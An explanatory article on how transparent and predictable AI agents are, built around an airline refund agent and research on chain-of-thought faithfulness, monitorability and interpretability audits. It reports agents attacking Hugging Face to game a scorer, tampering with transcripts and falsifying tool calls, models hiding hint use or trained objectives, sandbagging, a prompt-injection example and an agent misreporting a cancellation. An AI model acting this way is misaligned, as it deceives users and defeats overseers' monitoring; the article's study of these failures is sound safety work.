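# How transparent and predictable AI agents should be before deployment, and how opaque systems become accepted

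## What do transparency and predictability mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and acting on its surroundings. Companies use agents to write software, file expenses and deal with customers. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text until it can continue a text usefully. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical values, called weights, that are adjusted during training, rather than from rules that people write. When an agent refuses a request or changes a record, often neither its user nor the company that built it can fully explain why.

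Debate about whether AI agents are fit to use concerns two properties, transparency and predictability. Transparency means that a named person can get the information needed to know what a system did and why. Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will do, or when it will fail. A system is opaque if its users or overseers cannot tell why it produced a given decision. A system can be opaque without being unpredictable, and vice versa.

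### A refund request, step by step

An airline's customer-service agent is a good example because researchers have published a complete one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and has language models book, change, cancel and refund trips. The model receives a written policy and thirteen tools, which are small programs it can call by name. Six of them write to the booking database. A second language model plays the customer. The 2024 scores are out of date, but agents of this kind still work the same way.

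The tools have plain names. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which uses a later version of the airline, lists tools for reading a reservation, cancelling it, sending a compensation certificate and transferring the customer to a human. The policy is in ordinary English. In the version that *τ²-Bench* (2025) prints, the agent must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before it changes the database. It must deny requests that break the policy, and may transfer the customer to a human only when its tools cannot handle the request. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reproduces a further rule that lets any customer cancel within 24 hours of booking.

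In a sample conversation from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), a customer wants to cancel a trip because her plans have changed. The agent asks for the reason, then replies that the policy does not allow cancellation for a change of plan because her ticket is basic economy, more than 24 hours old and without travel insurance. The customer asks for a ten per cent refund, then for a voucher. The agent refuses both and cites the policy again.

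An exchange like that runs as a loop. The scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools, sends the model one long text containing the policy, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. The model outputs a request to look up the reservation. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text, and sends the whole text back. The model then produces the next step, which may be another lookup, a question to the customer, a refusal or a cancellation. The loop continues until the conversation ends or a human takes over.

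*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same cycle of planning, acting, observing and adjusting. It divides an agent into the model, the harness (its instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment (where it runs and which files or systems it can reach). The agent's behaviour depends on all four, so an airline that swaps one tool or edits one line of the policy has, in effect, a different agent, even though the model is the same.

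A rule makes an agent's behavior more predictable when it is enforced by code than when the model has to apply it. In Yao and colleagues' airline, the tools' code enforces some rules: if a payment method is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error whatever the model has written. Other rules exist only as sentences in the policy. For example, the free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin, and the model itself fills in how many bags the customer must pay for. Someone who reads the baggage rule therefore knows what number the model should enter, but not what it will enter.

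### What the airline can know about one refusal

Suppose the customer complains the next day, and an employee has to find out what went on.

The employee first needs auditability, the ability to reconstruct what an agent did. A good log would contain the customer's messages, each tool call with its inputs, the database's responses, and the wording of the policy that day. With that log, the employee can establish that the agent read the right reservation and issued no refund. The outcome alone would not be enough. Yao and colleagues score an agent by checking that the final state of the database matches the one correct state and that the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. They point out that an agent can pass both checks while breaking the rules, for example by processing a change without the customer's confirmation.

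Legibility is a person's ability to understand an agent's plan, tool choices and reasoning, and a complete record does not guarantee it. A refusal after one lookup is easy to follow. But if a rebooking took forty calls, with two abandoned itineraries and a recalculated fare, an employee who has ten minutes for the complaint may still be unable to follow it, even with every step logged.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand the model's internal computation. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for a human's ability to understand the cause of a decision or a model's logic, and keeps "explainability" for the techniques that help. The narrower sense is more useful for agents because it separates an account of the tool calls from an account of how the weights turned a page of policy and a reservation record into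 a refusal. The employee might want either, but no log contains the second.

Predictability means being able to tell before launch how an agent will behave. A manager wants to know how the agent will treat the next ten thousand people who ask for a refund, which of them it will wrongly refuse, and whether anyone will get a voucher by persisting. Predictability depends partly on consistency, which is how far the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Yao and colleagues measured consistency by running each task several times and counting how often every run succeeded.

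### Opaque to whom, and why

Anyone who calls an agent transparent has to say to whom. The model's developer holds the weights and can experiment on them, but may not be able to see the airline's bookings. The airline wrote the policy and keeps the logs, but may well run the agent on another company's platform. Air India, for example, uses Salesforce's agents to process refunds and name changes and has cut refund times from about 14 days to four hours, according to Salesforce statements reported in Business Standard's *Air India expands Salesforce's AI use to streamline customer services* (2026). The passenger in such an arrangement receives only an email. In the simulated airline, likewise, the customer cannot see the exchanges between the agent and its tools. A travelling companion on the same reservation, who never spoke to the agent, may learn of the cancellation only at the airport.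 A regulator can see whatever the law entitles it to demand.

People need different kinds of transparency from an AI agent, at different times. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, sorts the field partly by audience (end users, developers, auditors, regulators and third parties) and partly by stage (during design, during operation, and after an outcome). A customer who has been refused something wants a reason she can contest. The manager who approves the launch wants evidence months earlier, and a transcript of one refusal is of little help to him.

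The reasons information is missing also vary. *How the machine "thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The airline may not publish the agent's instructions, and the model's developer may not release the weights. The second is lack of expertise, since most customers could not interpret the tool log if the airline sent it to them. The third is the scale of the computation and the way learning systems work. Even a specialist with the weights, the policy and the full log faces billions of arithmetic operations that do not correspond to any steps of human reasoning. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a competent auditor can make up for a customer's lack of expertise, but neither does much about the third source, so people who win a legal right to see the system may be disappointed.

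Philosophers of science had already met the problem of scale in computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether the result is justified. On this definition, a process can become less opaque to someone who learns more about it, as it does somewhat for the complaints employee who opens the log. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone if their nature prevents them from knowing all the relevant elements. He thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, since the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or follow.

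Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that this definition is unclear because it does not say which elements are relevant. The same objection applies to the refund agent. If the elements are large ones, such as the lookup, the question and the refusal, then there are few of them, the employee knows them all, and the agent is not opaque. If they are single multiplications, nobody can know them all, but single multiplications don't matter to anyone investigating a refund. Other philosophers have tried to repair the definition by saying that a computation is opaque when people cannot check its correctness by hand. That suits a climate simulation, where one worry is whether the machine has solved the equations properly. It is a poor fit for the refund agent, because the processor may have done every sum correctly even though the customer was entitled to her money.

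Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He wrote this definition for simulations, but it fits agents better than the one he criticises because it treats opacity as a matter of degree and focuses on the customer's question of why she was refused.

### Knowing the rules and foreseeing the result

A system's behaviour can be hard to foresee even when all its rules are public. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, with a fixed rule that produces the next row from the present one. In the automaton known as Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's present colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. The rule is easy to apply by hand, yet starting from a single black cell, it produces a pattern whose central column looks random.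 Stephen Wolfram, who made the rule famous, conjectured that there is no general shortcut, so finding the colour of the central cell after a million steps requires carrying out all the steps. Humphreys makes a related point about simulations of many interacting individuals, which produce large-scale patterns that people can find only by running the simulation.

Lithium is an example of the opposite case, a treatment that is fairly predictable but not transparent. Psychiatrists have prescribed it for bipolar disorder for decades. Trials show that it reduces relapses, and doctors know which blood levels are useful and which are toxic, but pharmacologists still disagree about how it works. Doctors can predict roughly how a group of patients will fare at a given dose, with less confidence about any individual patient. This knowledge applies to the kinds of patients and the doses that researchers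 have studied.

Both cases could occur at the airline. The company might publish the policy, the tools and every log, and still be unable to predict whether the agent will give in to the next customer who asks a fifth time for a voucher. Or the agent might refuse all of ten thousand ineligible refund requests while nobody can tell which sentence of the policy, or which habit from training, produces the refusals. That second agent is predictable for similar requests. Some knowledge of the mechanism would help predict what it would do after a change in the fare rules, so transparency and predictability are related even though an agent can have one without the other.

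Test runs predict an AI agent's behavior less reliably than they predict the automaton's. Rule 30 gives the same pattern every time, so anyone with a computer can run it in advance and see the result. An airline can test its agent too, but the model's output usually involves some chance, and the customers in the test are not the ones the agent will serve after deployment.

### What agents add to the opaque classifier

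Burrell was writing about classifiers, programs such as spam filters that take an input and return a label. An airline could use one to decide refunds, based on the fare class, the hours since booking and the insurance status. Researchers have well-known methods for probing such a system from outside, by varying the inputs and recording which ones change the answer. As Zhu and colleagues argue, these methods fit agents poorly. The main reason is that an agent gathers its own inputs as it runs, whereas a classifier's are fixed beforehand. An explanation of why an agent refused a refund must therefore also cover why it looked up one record and not another.

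The steps also depend on each other. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, that gives about 90 per cent for ten steps and 61 per cent for fifty. Independence is a simplification, because an agent may recover after an error message, while one misread booking date can spoil everything that follows.

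An AI agent's mistake may change a database before anyone reviews it, whereas a classifier's mistaken label may have no effect until a person acts on it. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a travel blog post, gives one passenger's account of such a mistake. She asked Delta's AI Concierge to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep the return. It replied that the return remained booked. The refund record she posted lists both flights and shows that all 32,400 miles were returned to her account, and Delta's staff reportedly told her that they could not restore the trip. The post's guess is that either the agent submitted a cancellation of the whole ticket or Delta's systems treated its request as one, and that the reply described what she had wanted instead of what the system had done. Nobody outside Delta can tell which of these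 happened. Human airline agents have made similar mistakes for years, as the post fairly points out, but an airline can ask a human agent what she typed.

Outside content can also change what an agent does, because everything reaches the model as text and some of that text comes from strangers. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing an order to ignore previous instructions and forward the user's last ten messages to an attacker. This is called prompt injection. At the airline, a passenger could attach a doctor's note with an instruction in white type to issue a certificate. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such patterns and monitors for attacks, but concedes that even together its safeguards are no guarantee. This makes an agent harder to predict, since a forecast of its behaviour has to cover every document that anyone might send it.

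Legitimate instructions can be just as invisible to the people they affect. The customer does not see the policy text that the airline places before her first message, and the airline can rewrite it overnight without telling her. The work may also pass through several agents. Anthropic notes that its products increasingly hand parts of a task to subagents working in parallel, so users can no longer follow the workflow as a single thread of actions. An airline might have one agent read the emails, another check the fare rules and a third issue payments. If the fare-checking agent wrongly reports that the customer has no insurance, the paying agent's log will show a refusal that was correct under the policy but based on false information from the other agent.

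## Do an agent's logs and stated reasons show why it acted?

People who investigate an agent's decision usually start with the readable record, which can include a log of actions, the inputs and outputs of each tool, a plan, the chain of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons, before it answers or acts), and a summary of that text. The log and the tool records are evidence of what happened. Only the chain of thought and its summary contain reasons, and experiments have repeatedly found that the reasons a model writes down can leave out something that changed its answer.

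### The record of one refusal

In the earlier example, an airline's agent refused to refund a customer's basic economy ticket. The action log can settle disputes about what happened, such as whether the agent looked at her booking. It can also rule out some explanations. If the agent never looked up her insurance, the refusal cannot have been based on that check. But the log would look the same whether the agent applied the 24-hour rule correctly, misread the booking date, or reacted to a remark in her profile about earlier complaints.

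The tool inputs and outputs narrow this down. If the database returned a booking made three days earlier and no insurance, the policy justified the refusal, and the airline may not need to know more. If the database showed that she was insured, the employee has found an error and can pay her without knowing what caused it. The tool records cannot show which piece of information led to the refusal, because the model received all of it, along with the policy and her messages.

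Some agents also write a plan, such as checking eligibility, explaining the rule and offering a rebooking. A plan adds little when the agent refuses a request after one lookup. When a rebooking took forty tool calls, the plan helps the employee group them by purpose and see where the agent changed course. But the model usually writes its plan before it has the tool results, so the plan cannot explain a decision that depended on one of those results.

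The agent might write in its chain of thought that the fare is basic economy, that the customer has no insurance, and that the policy therefore forbids a refund. This explanation may well be faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the decision. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways an explanation can be unfaithful. The model may in effect settle on a refusal as soon as it processes the words "basic economy", and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, while the words do not reflect that computation. Or the choice of words may carry information that a human reader cannot see, which researchers call steganography.

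Many users never see this text because providers often show them a summary instead, usually written by another model. Davies and Bearman give two reasons why developers withhold the original: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The employee may learn from a summary that the agent considered the fare class. But the summary is poor evidence that the agent did not consider something else, because the agent may have left that out of its written reasoning or the summariser may have dropped it. Davies and Bearman want developers to give the raw text to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies, but their list does not include an airline's complaints department.

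### Testing a stated reason with a planted hint

Nobody can tell from a single chain of thought whether it is faithful, because the true cause of the decision is unknown. Researchers address this by introducing a cause themselves. At the airline, a tester could run a borderline refund request 100 times as it stands, then 100 times with a note in the customer's profile that she often complains, which should not matter under the policy. Suppose the agent refuses 20 times without the note and 70 times with it. The note then accounts for about 50 of the 70 refusals. If only ten of those 70 chains of thought mention the note, at least about 40 omit it even though it caused the refusal.

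The method is popular because the tester needs no access to the model's weights. But while the tester knows that the note caused about 50 refusals, they cannot tell whether it caused any particular one. The test also covers only the influences that somebody thought to plant.

The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. Of the six kinds of hint, some were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and others were improper, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged using the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average,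 and R1's did so in 39 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 are long out of date, so nobody should apply these percentages to a current agent. The finding still matters because the chains of thought looked ordinary, and an employee who read one would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

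Some researchers think such tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short account of a large computation omits something, and an agent that did weigh the fare class has not given a false reason by leaving out the note. This is a fair point about what "unfaithful" should mean, but it would not help the customer, because the note is what she would want to contest.

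*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on where and how a cue reaches the model. An airline's agent takes in text from the policy, the customer and the database, so a faithfulness rate measured for the customer's remarks may not hold for notes in the database.

Tests with planted hints mainly detect justifications written after the fact. Researchers check whether a model depends on what it writes by altering or deleting parts of the reasoning and seeing whether its performance suffers. They check for hidden information by rewording the text while keeping its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set of such tests. Anthropic does publish scores for unfaithful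 reasoning, which show that it is consistently present but less common in the company's more powerful models. Some evidence from outside the companies is more favourable. Mayne and colleagues, cited by Davies and Bearman, evaluated 18 frontier models and found that the models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour.

### Using the reasoning as a warning

Recognizing that an agent is about to do something wrong requires less than a complete explanation of its behavior. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell what an agent is doing from its reasoning and actions. The reader is usually another model, because agents produce far more text than people can check.

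In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a set of monitorability evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues). *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of them, explains how they work. A monitor reads a model's chain of thought and some context, but not the final answer, and tries to predict something about the model's behaviour. In an intervention evaluation, researchers change the input, as in the hint test, and the monitor looks for the effect of that change in the reasoning. In a process evaluation, it looks for a step the task requires, such as the theorem used in a proof. In an outcome-property evaluation, it tries to predict a feature of the answer, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task when it lacked the necessary information. An airline could use this last type of monitor to catch replies that promise a refund the agent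 has not issued.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses this result to interpret its own measurements. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so an airline that shortens its agent's reasoning to save on fees may also make the agent harder to monitor.

A model's reasoning can be useful to a monitor even when nobody can explain the mechanism behind the answer, and researchers can find part of the mechanism even when the reasoning doesn't help a monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, demonstrated both cases with three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). In one study, they gave the models factual questions with a hint that appealed to authority. A monitor correctly identified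 when the hint changed the answer, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In the other study, about security vulnerabilities, they found evidence of an internal representation that influenced the output, but a monitor with access to the correct answer did no better than always guessing the most common one. A company therefore needs separate evidence that a monitor can use a model's reasoning and that the mechanism behind the model's answers is understood.

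Developers' recent results on monitorability are mixed, and several point to a decline. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor. Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", according to Davies and Bearman, but still finds the model's reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. These companies run different evaluations, mostly in private, so outsiders cannot rank their models or check the size of the change.

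Researchers also measure controllability, a model's ability to reshape its chain of thought on request. This is one of the abilities a model would need to hide its reasoning from a monitor, though a model that has it may never use it that way. Anthropic found slightly more controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version, and Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. How much controllability matters for monitoring is unclear. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored across 12 models, and found that the relationship depended on which control task and which evaluation the researchers chose.

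### Why readable reasoning may not last

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak and colleagues argued that readable reasoning is a valuable but fragile way to oversee AI systems, and that it should be protected. They came from several AI companies and research groups and, according to Gizmodo, included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is valuable because most language models can do only a limited amount of sequential calculation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model that pursues something complicated must therefore put part of its work where a monitor can read it. Models also tend to reason in ordinary language when they don't need to, because they learned from human writing, but further training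 can change this habit.

The argument is therefore strongest for hard tasks. Emmons and colleagues support it in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Refusing a refund on a basic economy ticket probably takes very little reasoning, so the model could decide without writing its reasoning out, and the text could omit the real cause. A long rebooking is more likely to need written reasoning. In the hint experiments, however, Chen and colleagues found that models acknowledged hints less often on the harder of their two sets of questions. One possible explanation is that, with a hint, even a hard question doesn't require much reasoning.

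Training is the most immediate threat to readable reasoning. A developer who sees a model write about cheating may be tempted to penalise it for writing this, but Davies and Bearman warn that doing so pressures the model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. Training based only on results can reduce readability more slowly, because it doesn't reward the model for staying readable. Some models' reasoning has already become harder to read. An OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed plain-language "translations" beside extracts from their reasoning, presumably because readers could not follow the originals. Davies and Bearman propose that developers rate readability on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).

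A change of design could remove the written reasoning altogether. In latent reasoning, a model passes numbers instead of words from one step to the next. Davies and Bearman know of no confirmed case among the most advanced models, but they expect competition to push companies towards latent reasoning because it could make models cheaper and more capable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read the reasoning steps.

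Not every new design has this effect. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* tested a version of Google's Gemma model that works on a whole block of text at a time instead of writing word by word, and found it about as easy to monitor as ordinary Gemma. The paper cautions that this may be because the model still reasoned in sequence from one block to the next.

Training can also restore some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) used additional training to substantially restore it in models where it had been deliberately degraded, for example by compressing their reasoning. The same method improved undegraded models on three safety benchmarks. Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. This result makes that request more practical, but a developer would still have to choose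 to pay for the extra training, which its competitors may not do.

### Reconstructing motives after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Their assigned tasks did not call for the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can learn about agents' motives from a nearly complete record and how much remains doubtful.

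The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another. They concluded that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. The agents also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the tasks. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems mostly hoping to learn how that scorer worked.

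To check this, METR had AI analysts label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The analysts found interest in the scorer in 97 cases, interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, a direct assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help the group in 21. When they had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the labels in detail.

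METR has stronger evidence about what the agents recognised. The agents often wrote explicitly in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one justified going ahead with "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test.

The chains of thought also changed how the action log could be interpreted. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases METR examined, their reasoning about such tampering always concerned the scorer. Reasoning about how to escape human notice was rare and weak, though anyone who saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that they were hiding from people. The agents also seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training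 on them, which would support Korbak and colleagues' advice. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its monitoring of chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if it had been running at the time.

Even the factual part of this record was sometimes wrong. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. In one case, a command that should have printed REAL returned SPOOFTEST. METR found only small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. An airline's log of tool calls is good evidence only if the agent cannot write to it.

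The investigators could not do most of the reading themselves, so they gave it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says these agents were often unreliable. They missed data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of them described how an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 per cent of the attackers had also been instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its analysts had misled it. Providers' reasoning summaries may have similar faults, because they are also one model's account of another model's text.

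Readers of the published report have even less direct access to the evidence. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. In some paraphrases, METR marked phrases it could not understand.

METR could not investigate why the agents had these motives. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in, but the effects of training were outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR's wider proposal for such investigations separates two questions: how an agent's reasoning developed, and which training runs, if any, produced the behaviour. Investigating both fully could take weeks or months. The investigators also could not run new tests on the main model involved, because OpenAI had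 deactivated it. They therefore could not use the hint experiments' method of changing one circumstance, such as the contact between agents, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

METR's account of the motives is probably right in outline, since what the agents wrote fits their actions and their messages to each other. METR says it is less confident than it would be about a simpler incident. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, and an airline would not spend that much to investigate a disputed ticket.

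### Would a standard record help?

Raza and colleagues, most of them at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Canada, propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, a standardised record meant to serve several transparency goals at once. It accompanies a task from its design-stage specifications through to its outcome, with integrity checks along the way. Their survey of transparency in agents also lists what people might want to inspect: an agent's goals, its beliefs about the world, its plans, its memory, its tools' inputs and outputs, the policies it works under, and the outcomes.

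For the refused refund, such a packet could contain the policy as it stood that day, the reservation as the database returned it, and the agent's reply. Another company's auditor would know where to find each. Integrity checks could expose falsified tool calls like those in the OpenAI transcripts, if the checks ran where the agent could not reach them. This makes agents easier to audit, and many companies would benefit from it.

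The gain in legibility is smaller. A standard layout helps a person find things, which may be enough to understand the agent's steps when it refused a request after one lookup. When a rebooking took forty calls, somebody still has to pick out the few that mattered. The complaints employee doesn't have time to do that, and if a model does it, the employee is again relying on a summary.

A packet also cannot make the agent's stated reasons true. A database does not contain the agent's goals and beliefs, which would have to come from the model's own text, someone's interpretation of its actions, or readings of its internal activations, which bring their own difficulties. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists inadequate audit trails as a governance failure and after-the-fact rationalisation as a separate transparency failure. The packet addresses only the audit trail.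 If an agent refuses a refund because of a note about complaints but writes that it refused because of the fare class, a well-kept packet will prove that nobody altered the explanation, but the explanation will still be false.

Raza and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in current methods for explaining agents' use of tools and memory, conveying uncertainty, and working out which of several agents was responsible for a result. Testers could use the planted hint to find out how much their packet helps. They could influence some of the airline agent's refusals with a note in the customer's profile, give the packets to complaints staff, and count how many staff identify the note within ten minutes.

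## Can looking inside the model show what an agent will do?

A model's written reasoning can leave out the cause of a decision, but anyone who has the model's weights can record the computation that produced the decision. A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the output. Their methods have revealed facts about models that were not apparent from their behaviour, and Anthropic now uses these methods before it releases a model. The methods cannot yet show that a model lacks a harmful tendency, and they work better on a single output than on an agent's whole run.

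### What the main methods can establish

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To find out whether the airline's model represents a customer's insurance status, a researcher could record its activations on 1,000 conversations with insured customers and 1,000 with uninsured ones, train the probe to tell them apart, and test it on new conversations. If the probe is right 98 per cent of the time, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show that the model used it when it refused the refund. A probe also finds only what somebody trained it to find, so a probe for bad actions needs labelled examples of bad actions.

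A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without a list of things to look for, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic or situation. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which words it makes more likely. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the testing report published with that model in September 2025, describes one feature that responds to boilerplate or nonsensical text and makes the word "lorem", from the dummy Latin that designers use as a placeholder, more likely. Another language model wrote most of the labels, and any label can be wrong, so an active feature is a lead for an investigator to follow up.

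An attribution graph traces one output back through the model. Researchers replace parts of the model with a simpler approximation made of features, then calculate how strongly each feature influenced later features and the output. The resulting diagram shows a possible route, for example from a refund request to a refusal. It covers one prompt and describes the approximation, so researchers have to confirm it by changing features in the real model. This kind of tracing can contradict a model's own account of what it did. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the method a language model describes for addition has little to do with how it reached the sum.

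Steering tests whether a model's activations influence its behaviour by changing them. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest replies, and calculate the difference in activations. They then add that difference to the model's activations while it responds to something else. If the model's behaviour changes, the difference can influence it. But steering can also push a model into states that it would never reach by itself. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults that they did not have.

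### Searching for a planted objective

The obvious test of these methods is to hide something in a model and see whether investigators can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores it, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

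The study also contributed two methods that need no access to activations. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the investigator removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. A model that has learned to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in either setting. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a similar game in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

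A contest with one model and four teams cannot show which methods work best, and nobody can repeat it with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind of model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to anyone who appears to work at Anthropic. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An investigating agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

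With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text, and it needed no access to activations. Tools that read or altered the activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. Steering towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent because it produced false confessions, which led the agent to pursue problems that did not exist.

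The internal tools helped with some behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. When it also had a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in eight runs. In other cases the agent failed to interpret the evidence. Some models cheated on programming tasks by writing code that simply returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles.

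These results may understate what internal methods can do, since a more capable investigator might use the same tools better. They may also overstate it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this sort can leave traces that are unusually easy to read, while a tendency that develops gradually in ordinary training may leave none.

A company that audits a new model also does not know whether the model has a hidden tendency. Suppose the company thinks the chance is 10 per cent, and its audit would detect such a tendency 58 per cent of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5 per cent. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. An audit with that success rate would lower the chance only to about 8 per cent.

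### Internal analysis before a release

Anthropic used these methods to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and believes this was the first such audit of a frontier model. The behavioural results were very good. In one set of tests, on whether a model would act deceptively to advance its own goals, the model took a deceptive action in two of about 52,000 prompts. However, it was also much more likely than earlier models to write that it might be in a test, so Anthropic wanted to know whether it behaved well because it had recognised the tests.

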